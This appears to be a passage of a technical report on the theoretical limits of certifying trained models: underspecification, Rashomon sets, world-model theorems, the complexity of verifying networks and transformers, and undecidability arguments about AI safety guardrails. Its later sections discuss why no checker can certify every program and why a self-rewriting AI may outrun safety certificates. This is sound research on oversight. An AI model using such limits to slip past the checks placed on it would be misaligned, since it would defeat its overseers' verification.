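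BiT is larger than ResNet-50 and its copies disagreed less, but they shared their first stage of training and differed only in the second, so this doesn't show that size reduces the ambiguity. Size doesn't explain all of the ambiguity, either. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from British patients' genes, choosing differently among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The predictors did about equally well on other British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, and the correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

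In the language model BERT, the differences concerned gender stereotypes. The researchers trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test. The researchers then measured how strongly each model linked professions with men or women. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The test scores alone would have given no reason to prefer one model to another.

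D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of a conflict between accuracy on the training source and accuracy elsewhere. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The most accurate function on the training source has to use the ink, so it fails where there is none. In Ben-David's bound, such a conflict raises λ, while underspecification falls under the divergence term. With underspecification, a good function exists and may even be in the version space, but the training data don't favor it.

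Changing the seed finds only functions that training tends to return, so these experiments can show that a behaviour is unsettled but not that it is settled. Even if fifty copies agree on an input, another could differ. The causes are also unclear. AISI lists among its open questions how much a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its random starting weights.

### Bounding a property over every good function

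When training may return any of several equally good functions, one can try to certify all of them together. A *Rashomon set* contains every function in the class whose error is below a chosen limit. If a property holds for every function in the set, it is certified for whichever function training returns, provided that function's error is below the limit.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici apply this idea to how much a function depends on one of its inputs. They measure a function's reliance on an input by shuffling that input's values among the examples and seeing how much the error rises. *Model class reliance* is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance among functions in the Rashomon set.

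Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on half the time and agree in 99% of cases, and the right answer is the state of A. Of the 16 functions of two switches, four have an error of at most 2%: "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B". Shuffling A raises the error of "A" by 50 percentage points, that of "A and B" and "A or B" by 25, and that of "B" by 0. This increase measures how much a function relies on A, and since it ranges from 0 to 50 points among the four, accuracy alone guarantees almost nothing about reliance on A. If the designer leaves B out of the input, only "A" is accurate enough, so the increase must be 50 points.

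For a fixed error limit, enlarging the class can widen the range but never narrow it, because it only adds functions to the set. Better data can narrow the range again. If A and B agreed in only 90% of cases, "B" would have an error of 10%, and "A and B" and "A or B" would each have an error of 5%. Only "A" would meet the 2% limit, so every function within the limit would rely fully on A, even though the class would still contain all 16 functions.

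### Agents that must contain a model of the world

Good performance can require much more complex properties than this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, regardless of its architecture or training.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state. Its *policy* is a function that receives a goal and the history so far and always returns the same action for the same input. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the lift, then press the button", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.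 The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets and inferring a probability from its choices. Suppose pressing the lift button works 30% of the time, and the goal is to press it 100 times and have it work either at most k times or more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of these options with its first action. An ideal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards, so the point where it switches reveals the probability, 30/100. An agent with a limited failure rate can choose the worse option only when the two are close enough in probability, so its choices still locate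 the button's probability approximately. This method doesn't require looking inside the agent or waiting for it to press any buttons.

When P = 0.3, the failure rate is 10% and the depth is 101, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound at depth 901. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, a 10% failure rate and depth 101 give a bound of nearly 0.005, almost five times P, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened.

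Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect at goals concerning only the very next state need not contain a model of its environment, so only goals that look further ahead can require one. They also object that a policy which takes the same action in every state can satisfy the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often taken to show that every good controller contains a model of what it controls.

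In one experiment, agents were trained on random movements through an environment with 20 states and five actions, and the transition probabilities were recovered from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption and makes its bound vacuous. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

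The assumption is very demanding. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. The proof uses far fewer, about n for each transition. But those goals effectively test knowledge of the transition probabilities, so it is less surprising that an agent that does well on them must contain those probabilities.

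More ordinary goals require an agent to encode much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a single reward. Its optimal policy contains n·log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions this is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of that environment consists of 2,000 probabilities.

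Later work has removed some of the other assumptions. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Some such limit is necessary, because an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin for every bet and win half the time, which gives it a failure rate of at most one half. Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of the state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, obtain a similar result for such agents by assuming that an experimenter can restart the environment and repeat the questions.

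Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over the test goals. With an average shortfall of 1% and 10,000 attempts per goal, one version of the bound puts the average error at about 3.2 percentage points, plus a small extra term, and 1.5 of those points remain however long the goals are. An average can again hide a serious gap, since one completely wrong probability among 2,000 adds only 0.05 points. Nayebi also proves that agents that see only part of the state must remember enough to tell apart histories that call for different predictions in the tests. This is weaker than recovering the hidden transition probabilities, which may not be possible because different hidden workings can produce the same observations.

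Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The guarantee therefore covers only what is tested, as it did for the functions in a version space. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

Richens and colleagues hope developers will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety. But as they note, an accurate world model helps with any well-defined objective. Proving that an agent contains one doesn't show whether its objectives are harmful.

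## The computational cost of checking a trained function

A trained function's weights determine its output on every input, even where the training data doesn't, so we can compute the output for any input we choose. But a worst-case property concerns every input, and there are usually too many to try. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that can run a language model but not look inside it may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens.

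A practical proof has to use the weights to cover many inputs at once. The difficulty depends on the hypothesis class, because a general checking method has to work for every function that training might return. Adding functions to the class, while writing them down the same way, can make the hardest case harder but never easier.

### Degrees of difficulty

Computer scientists rate a problem by how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. Here the description is the network's weights and the property to check. The ratings describe the hardest cases, and many others may be much easier.

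- A problem is *decidable* if some method always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes.
- A method runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length, such as the square. Problems with such a method count as easy.
- A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, as a completed sudoku grid is evidence that the puzzle has a solution. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all, and most researchers believe that none exists.
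- *NEXP* is defined like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long.
- The *EXPSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method solves them.
- A problem is *undecidable* if no method gives the right answer in every case. The classic example is whether a computer program will ever stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute.

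### Linear models and decision trees

Suppose a model approves a loan if the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ is positive, and we want to know whether changing each input by up to 0.1 could reverse a decision. The worst change for an approved applicant moves each input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, so no approval with a score above 0.6 can be reversed. For a picture with 3,072 inputs, the same check takes 3,072 additions. Bollig notes that more complicated questions, with several linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, reduce to linear programming, which takes polynomial time.

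A *decision tree* tests one input variable after another and ends at a *leaf*, which gives the answer. Each leaf covers a simple set of inputs, so we can check the leaves one by one to find out whether a tree ever approves an applicant with no income. We can also easily count the inputs that give a particular answer. In a tree over 20 on/off switches, a leaf reached after testing three of them covers 2¹⁷ settings, and adding up the settings covered by the "on" leaves gives the number that turn the output on. Nobody knows a fast, exact way to do this count for linear threshold functions with arbitrary weights.

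Some functions require enormous trees, so trees aren't the better choice for every function. A linear threshold function can represent the rule "on when at least 51 of 101 switches are on" with 101 equal weights and a threshold. A tree for the same rule must test switches until 51 of them turn out to be in the same position. Every path therefore tests at least 51 switches, which gives the tree at least 2⁵¹ leaves, or more than two quadrillion. Going through the leaves one by one is fast relative to the size of the tree, but this tree is too large to write down.

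### Where the cost comes from in ReLU networks

Bollig describes each ReLU unit by two cases. The unit either passes on its weighted sum unchanged or replaces it with zero. Once we fix a case for every unit, the whole network is linear and the check is easy.

The approximate maximum network from the start of this report has three ReLU units, which compute the sums

0.33·x₁ + 0.2·x₂, −0.1·x₁ + 1.13·x₂ and 1.03·x₁ − 1.03·x₂.

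If both inputs lie between 1 and 2, the first two sums are always positive. The sign of the third depends on which input is larger, so there are two cases to check:

output = 0.9972·x₂ − 0.0048·x₁ + 0.07 if x₁ ≤ x₂,
output = 0.9943·x₁ − 0.0019·x₂ + 0.07 if x₁ > x₂.

In each case, the difference between the output and the true maximum is linear, so its extreme values occur at the corners of a triangle. Evaluating the difference at those corners shows that the output always exceeds the true maximum by between 0.054 and 0.063. This certifies the network's accuracy for infinitely many inputs, although the network is not monotone.

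Each additional unit whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁷³ years.

The actual number of cases can be much smaller. If a network has only two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off across a straight line in the plane, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. Checking a smaller set of inputs can also reduce the number of cases. If x₁ lies between 1 and 1.4 and x₂ between 1.5 and 2, all three signs in the example are fixed, so one case is enough.

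But no method avoids the explosion for every ReLU network, unless all NP problems are easy. Bollig presents the standard proof, which turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "switch 1, 2 or 3 is on", and it is NP-complete to decide whether some setting of the switches meets them all. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, the formula

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

gives 0 when all three switches are off and 1 otherwise. For a switch that should be off, we replace x by 1 − x. Adding up the results for k conditions gives a network that returns k exactly when the setting solves the puzzle.

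A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle. So the proof adds two units for each input to compute

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the network can return k while all these extra outputs are zero. A fast method for checking which outputs a ReLU network can reach would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

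Deciding whether a network has a bad input is in NP because such an input is short evidence that a property fails. Certification requires showing that no bad input exists, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every network. Bollig also considers questions that go beyond looking for one bad input, such as whether a network can produce every possible output. These are decidable for ReLU networks, but the NP result doesn't cover them.

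With smooth activation functions, checking a trained function may not even be decidable. Bollig shows that for a set of activation functions that includes the common sigmoid and tanh functions, a general method of checking would settle Tarski's exponential function problem. This problem, which is still open, is whether a method exists for deciding all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function.

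*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that allowing a small tolerance makes the problem easier again. The checker must answer "unsafe" if some output comes within a distance δ of a forbidden region, and "safe" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, even if no layer has more than six units.

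### Networks that run for many steps

Making a network narrow doesn't make it easy to check. Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer that take their own output as the next input, much as a controller acts again and again. They ask whether the network can get from one given box of values into another. The answer's difficulty depends on how many steps are allowed:

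- If the limit on the number of steps is about as large as the description of the problem is long, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is written in ordinary digits, so that 31 digits are enough for 10³⁰ steps, it is NEXP-complete.
- Without a limit, it is undecidable.

A recurrent ReLU network can simulate any computer program, using a fixed number of repetitions for each step. It stores the program's memory as the digits of a base-4 number, with 1 for "0" and 3 for "1". The memory 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64, or about 0.484. Numbers that start with the digit 1 are at most 0.5 and numbers that start with 3 are at least 0.75, and this gap lets ReLU units read the first digit reliably.

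Most numbers in the starting box contain invalid digits, so they don't represent any memory. The network uses one of its four values to record whether the simulation has read an invalid digit, so these numbers can't produce a false "yes".

A *recurrent network* reads a text one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its *state*, at each symbol. The *emptiness problem* asks whether the network accepts at least one text. For a spam filter, this is whether at least one possible email would be flagged. Bollig proves that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks with ReLU units and a sigmoid output. Such a network can track the probabilities in a machine that moves at random between finitely many states as it reads a text. No method can decide, for every such machine, whether some text gives it more than a given chance of ending in an accepting state.

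Both undecidability results assume exact arithmetic, with no limit on the number of digits. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A state of D numbers with k bits each can take at most 2^(kD) values, so the network is a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states, and emptiness is decidable. This may be little help in practice, because a state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible values, a number with 4,817 digits.

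### Short descriptions that are hard to check

Fixed precision doesn't make transformers easy to check either. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analyse a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects texts. Its attention selects the single highest-scoring position in the text instead of averaging over many. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer rejects every text (emptiness) is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept exactly the same texts (equivalence).

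Fixed-precision transformers are harder to check than recurrent networks because they can describe some sets of texts exponentially more compactly. Greater expressive power isn't the reason, since recurrent networks can recognise every set of texts that these transformers can, and others as well. For example, a recurrent network can accept exactly the texts that consist of an even number of a's by using one bit that flips at every letter, but no transformer of this kind can accept exactly those texts.

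For example, a text might list the successive contents of a computer's memory, one row after another. Each cell in a row starts with its address in binary, so with two-bit addresses a row has four cells, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The transformer accepts the text only if the rows count up in binary from all zeros to all ones.

The transformer can check this with two kinds of comparison. It attends to the previous cell to check whether the addresses are in order. It also attends to the most recent cell with the same address, which is the same cell in the row above, to check whether the content has changed correctly. It doesn't need to store the previous row, because the whole text remains available to it.

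With two-bit addresses, each row has four cells and the count takes 16 rows. With 20-bit addresses, each row has 1,048,576 cells and the count takes 2^1,048,576 rows, but the transformer grows only moderately because it still just compares addresses and neighbouring cells. A recurrent network reads each symbol once, so it has to store the row above. The shortest text that a finite automaton accepts is no longer than its number of states. An automaton that checks this count would therefore need at least 2^1,048,576 states, and a recurrent network would need at least 1,048,576 bits of memory.

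The same construction explains why it is so hard to decide emptiness, meaning whether a transformer accepts no text at all. Instead of counting, the rows can record the steps of any program whose memory fits in a row. The transformer then accepts some text if and only if the program can finish successfully. Deciding emptiness therefore means determining whether the program can finish, and that program may use exponentially more memory than it takes to describe the transformer.

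For a fixed-precision recurrent network, a checker can search for an accepted text one symbol at a time while storing only the current state. A standard search method does this with memory polynomial in the network's size, which is provably too little for checking the hardest transformers. So the transformer class is harder to check even though it recognises fewer sets of texts, which shows that expressiveness alone doesn't determine how hard checking is.

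Small changes to the transformer also affect how hard it is to check. In the construction, attention has to find the *most recent* cell with the same address. If attention can only look backwards and always picks the earliest of the best matches, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that emptiness is in NEXP, which most researchers believe is easier than EXPSPACE. They also report a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable if the number of bits can grow without limit, including for the averaging attention that real transformers use. How compactly such transformers can describe sets of texts at fixed precision remains an open question.

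| Class | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks | Can a given set of inputs produce a forbidden output? | Polynomial time |
| ReLU networks | The same | NP-complete |
| Narrow ReLU networks run repeatedly, no limit on steps | Can the network ever reach a forbidden region? | Undecidable |
| Recurrent networks, exact arithmetic | Does the network accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Transformers, fixed precision, attention to one position | Does the network accept any text? Do two networks accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |
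| Transformers, unbounded precision | Verification in general | Undecidable |

The table doesn't rank architectures, because its first two questions concern inputs of a fixed size, while the questions about texts allow any length. In some cases precision also matters more than architecture, since it separates decidable from undecidable problems for both recurrent networks and transformers.

### From a known trade-off to a general conjecture

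Researchers who expressed knowledge in logic faced a similar problem. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) cites 1987 work by Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque on the trade-off between what a logical language can express and how easy it is to reason in it. A richer language can state more facts, but working out what follows from them can take exponential time or become undecidable.

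Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis later compared ways of writing Boolean functions by how compact they are and which questions they make easy to answer. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues made a similar comparison for questions that ask for an explanation of a classifier's decision. Compactness and ease of answering have to be compared separately. Counting the inputs a function accepts is easy with a decision tree but not with a linear threshold function, yet a decision tree for the majority rule on the 101 switches would be too large to write down.

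Floridi proposes a single law for all AI systems. He defines a system's *certainty* C as one minus its highest probability of error on any input. Its *scope* S is the Kolmogorov complexity of its set of possible inputs plus that of its set of possible outputs, where Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes something. His conjecture is that

C · S ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system, with the same constant k for all of them. On this view, a pocket calculator can be perfectly reliable because its scope is tiny, while a chatbot must sometimes be wrong.

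The definitions don't support this conclusion. A program that reverses any text it receives has the same possible inputs and outputs as a chatbot, so it has the same scope, but it never makes a mistake. Floridi also requires k to be less than 1. Scope is a number of bits, so any error-free system, including the calculator, violates the inequality if its inputs and outputs take at least one bit to describe. Floridi exempts trivial devices with extremely restricted domains, but this exemption doesn't cover the text-reversing program, which accepts every text.

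Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of breadth. The phrase "all texts of up to a million characters" describes a vast set very briefly, while a list of a thousand random telephone numbers takes tens of thousands of bits to describe. A chatbot's task is hard because of the relation between its inputs and the right outputs, which S leaves out.

The formula for C measures how often a system errs and includes nothing about what can be proved, although Floridi describes C as a provable bound. A network that never erred would have C = 1 even if nobody could certify it. For many tasks, such as identifying dogs in photographs, the formula can't be applied because nobody can define the right answer for every input.

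Floridi presents the inequality as an open conjecture and suspects it may be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem. A revised version might avoid these counterexamples. But the results he cites to support it concern different obstacles, such as too few examples or too much computation, and they don't combine into one formula. The theorems about particular classes are narrower than Floridi's conjecture, but they specify exactly which question is hard and under what assumptions.

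### Whether trained networks are hard cases

These theorems concern the hardest network to check in each class, which is the main objection to drawing practical conclusions from them. People don't train networks to encode logic puzzles or to check a count with 2^1,048,576 rows, and a trained network might be much easier to check than the ones in the proofs.

The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues needs transformers that encode very large counters. It is an open question whether training can produce such compact transformers, and they call the experimental evidence mixed. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

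Real systems also limit the length of their inputs. Even with six-bit addresses, the shortest text that the counting transformer accepts has 2⁶⁴ rows, far more than any language model can read. If the length limit is comparable to the size of the network's description, emptiness is in NP, because an accepted text is then short enough to serve as evidence. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but far easier than EXPSPACE.

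*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that an undecidable problem can be manageable in practice. The paper uses C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn to do. One C-RASP program recognises correctly nested brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It rejects the text if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones, or if the totals differ at the end.

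No method can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one text. Jiang and colleagues translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that has powerful checking tools. Finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total for each of their benchmarks. But these were small programs found by a search procedure, not trained transformers, and the known translations from transformers to C-RASP cover only idealised transformers.

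The objection shows that a hardness theorem is no reason to give up on checking a particular network, but neither it nor any of these works proves that trained networks are easy to check. A developer who chooses a class with a fast checking method knows before training that the check will finish, whichever function training returns. With ReLU networks or transformers, the developer may have to train the network and run the check to find out whether it finishes.

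## Limits for classes that contain every program

With enough time, a developer can check any ReLU network of fixed size. But if training can return any program, the hypothesis class contains every computable function, and for almost any property worth proving, no checking method gives the right answer for every member.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given *non-trivial* property of its behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does rather than how it is written, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have the property or both lack it.

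"Never outputs 255" is one of these properties. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not, because it depends on the text of the program. "Doesn't output 255 within the first million steps" isn't one either, because it depends on the program's speed. We can check it by running the program for a million steps.

To prove the theorem, suppose that some checker is always correct. Let A be a program that has the property and B a program that lacks it. A third program can run the checker on its own text, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing itself. If the checker outputs "has the property", the third program then behaves like B. If the checker outputs "lacks the property", the third program behaves like A. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be correct.

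*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for the actions a program takes while it runs. This matters because a program can do damage without returning a result.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every function, but does not rule out deciding the question for a particular one. For example, the program "return 0" clearly never outputs 255. Much larger proofs are also possible, and Amer and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel that its developers verified.

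The theorem also allows procedures that are reliable in one direction. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers programs that must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Running a program and watching it will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure can confirm every program that complies. One program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It complies exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. If the rule is instead that every request must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm all the violations either, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so later.

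### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

A designer can avoid the problem by rejecting any program that arrives without a proof. In *proof-carrying code*, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it has the required property, and the recipient runs a simple checker on the proof. Checking always finishes, though searching for a proof may not. Pérez-Acle also mentions eBPF, whose verifier admits an extension to an operating-system kernel only if it can prove the extension safe.

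This rule changes a learner's hypothesis class. If training may return only programs with accepted proofs, every program in the class has the property, so the designer can again certify it in advance.

The smaller class leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program, which searches for an accepted proof of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A checker that accepts only valid proofs will never accept such a proof, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe but has no accepted proof. In a test with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the resulting programs were only 938 to 949 characters longer than the checkers.

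But excluding some safe programs need not exclude any safe behaviour. The program that searches forever does nothing visible, so it behaves like an empty loop, which is easy to certify. More generally, if a program never opens the safe, replacing every instruction to open it with an instruction to stop doesn't change its behaviour, because the program never reaches those instructions. Inspecting the new version is enough to show that it never opens the safe. So a designer can require proof that a program never performs a specified action without excluding any function that avoids that action.

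Requiring a proof of other properties does exclude some functions. Suppose the designer demands a proof that the program returns a number for every input. Suppose also that we list all the programs with accepted proofs and define a function whose answer to input k is one more than the kth program's answer to k. This function always returns a number, and a program can compute it. But no program that computes it has an accepted proof, because the function differs from the one computed by each program on the list.

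### A learner for every simple sequence

In these examples, the proof is about a finished program. One might also want to prove that a learning algorithm can learn everything in a very general class. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies this question for sequences of zeros and ones.

A *predictor* is a program that receives the first symbols of a sequence and always returns a guess at the next one. It *learns* the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a predictor or sequence is again its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program.

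For every predictor, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong, the one in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If a predictor first guesses 0 and then repeats the last symbol it saw, this sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The no-free-lunch theorem also implies that every learner does badly on some source, but it doesn't guarantee that the source is this simple.

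Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence on which it always fails can't be one of these, so its complexity must exceed n. Since the predictor is at most slightly simpler than that sequence,

complexity of the predictor ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however irregular its beginning. But only a complex predictor can learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity.

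Legg shows that such predictors exist and need not be much longer than n bits. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits. Let h be the number of these that produce symbols forever. A predictor that stores h can run all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough symbols, then copy the next symbol from one that matches the sequence so far. After enough symbols, only correct programs still match. Storing h takes about n bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's length. No program can compute h for every n, because a predictor could then contain that program instead of h and would be shorter than the inequality allows.

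### Why no proof can identify these predictors

Legg then asks whether mathematicians could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's proof that mathematics is incomplete. Fix a formal system, meaning a list of axioms and rules of proof, and assume that everything it proves about predictors is true. (Legg asks only that the system be free of contradictions, but the argument needs this stronger assumption.)

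A program can go through all proofs in the system until it finds a proof that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print p. This program consists of a fixed part, which describes the formal system, and the number n. Legg's way of coding numbers uses about 18 bits for an n of 1,000 and about 30 bits for an n of a million.

The search program is a description of p, so the complexity of p is at most the length of its fixed part plus the few bits needed to specify n. But the inequality above requires p to have a complexity of at least n − c. These bounds contradict each other once n is large enough, so the search can't succeed. For n above some threshold, the system can't prove that any particular predictor has this power, although infinitely many predictors have it.

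Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" bits, or only about 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

A longer list of axioms can raise the threshold. If we add the correct value of h as an axiom, the system can prove that the predictor built around h works. But h is about n bits long, and we would need some reason outside the system to believe the axiom.

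### How much Legg's theorem rules out

The sequences that force predictors to be complex are practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first one whose output matches those symbols, and predicts that program's next symbol.

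Any sequence that this predictor fails to learn must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps to compute up to its nth symbol, for infinitely many n. When n is 100, 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Legg has thus proved in advance that a simple learner succeeds on a very general class, which includes every sequence that anyone could compute for long.

The predictor is useless in practice, because guessing the 101st symbol could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A realistic theory would have to limit the computing time of both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences. Legg expects such a theory to be much harder to analyse. The theorem does not settle what we could prove about learners with limited computing time.

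Legg's argument doesn't prevent proofs of narrow safety properties either. It works because any predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n must itself be complex, whereas a program that never outputs 255 can be one line long. A search through proofs of that property would find short programs, so no contradiction would follow. The property is also provable for some very complex programs. For example, a million-line program provably never outputs 255 if its last step replaces every 255 with 254.

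Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a similar argument but claims too much. Hasan considers records of an AI system's input, its output and the policy that the output should obey, and concludes that no fixed formal system can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. But the theorem shows only that, for large n, the system can't prove the combined statement "this record complies and its complexity is greater than n". The second half is unprovable on its own, by Chaitin's result. If the policy limits a car's planned speed to 50 km/h, a checker can verify compliance just by reading the planned speed, however complex the camera image in the record is.

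### Undecidability in arguments about AI systems

Several writers have used these theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Both Pérez-Acle and Amer et al. build on a construction by Alfonseca et al., in which a program simulates another computation and harms people only if that computation finishes. A method for deciding whether any given program will harm people would therefore also decide whether any given computation finishes, which is impossible.

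Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is impossible to prove a particular program safe, though doing so may be very hard. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that designers could avoid having to judge an arbitrary system by building a particular one with safety in mind. But it concludes that the theorem will probably apply in practice, because it puts the chance that the first general AI will come from such a project at about 9% at most. Even if that estimate is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system built without any thought for safety is still one particular program.

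Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same self-reference to compare AI systems with people. Suppose an AI system judges whether programs always finish, and may answer "don't know". A program can run the system on the program's own text, loop forever if the answer is "always finishes", and otherwise stop. Answering "always finishes" would make that answer false, so a system that never makes a false claim must answer something else, and the program stops. A person who assumes the system makes no false claims can prove in a few lines that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system can't reason at human level, which they define as solving every problem a person can provably solve. One artificial program is enough to fail this definition, and they note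 that looser definitions could avoid the conflict.

A common reply to arguments from undecidability is that real systems are finite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a network with inputs of L bits always finishes, so in principle a checker could try all 2^L inputs. They recommend building systems from components with proven properties and forcing these systems to stop after a fixed number of steps. Similarly, Amer and colleagues point out that if a language model's outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists for any policy. However, if the policy is undecidable, no single method can construct the filter for every maximum length.

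Checking a finite system can still take far too much computation. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it never will. Pérez-Acle proves, under standard assumptions about computers, that any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some such programs.

This proof again uses programs that run the checker on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicts. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, leaving out those whose behaviour the analysis couldn't settle. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of them. This suggests that hard cases are rare among short random programs, but trained networks and programs designed to pass the check are not random, so the result may not apply to them.

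Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects the reply that AI systems escape these limits because they are finite. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, so Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the AI's behaviour has stopped changing.

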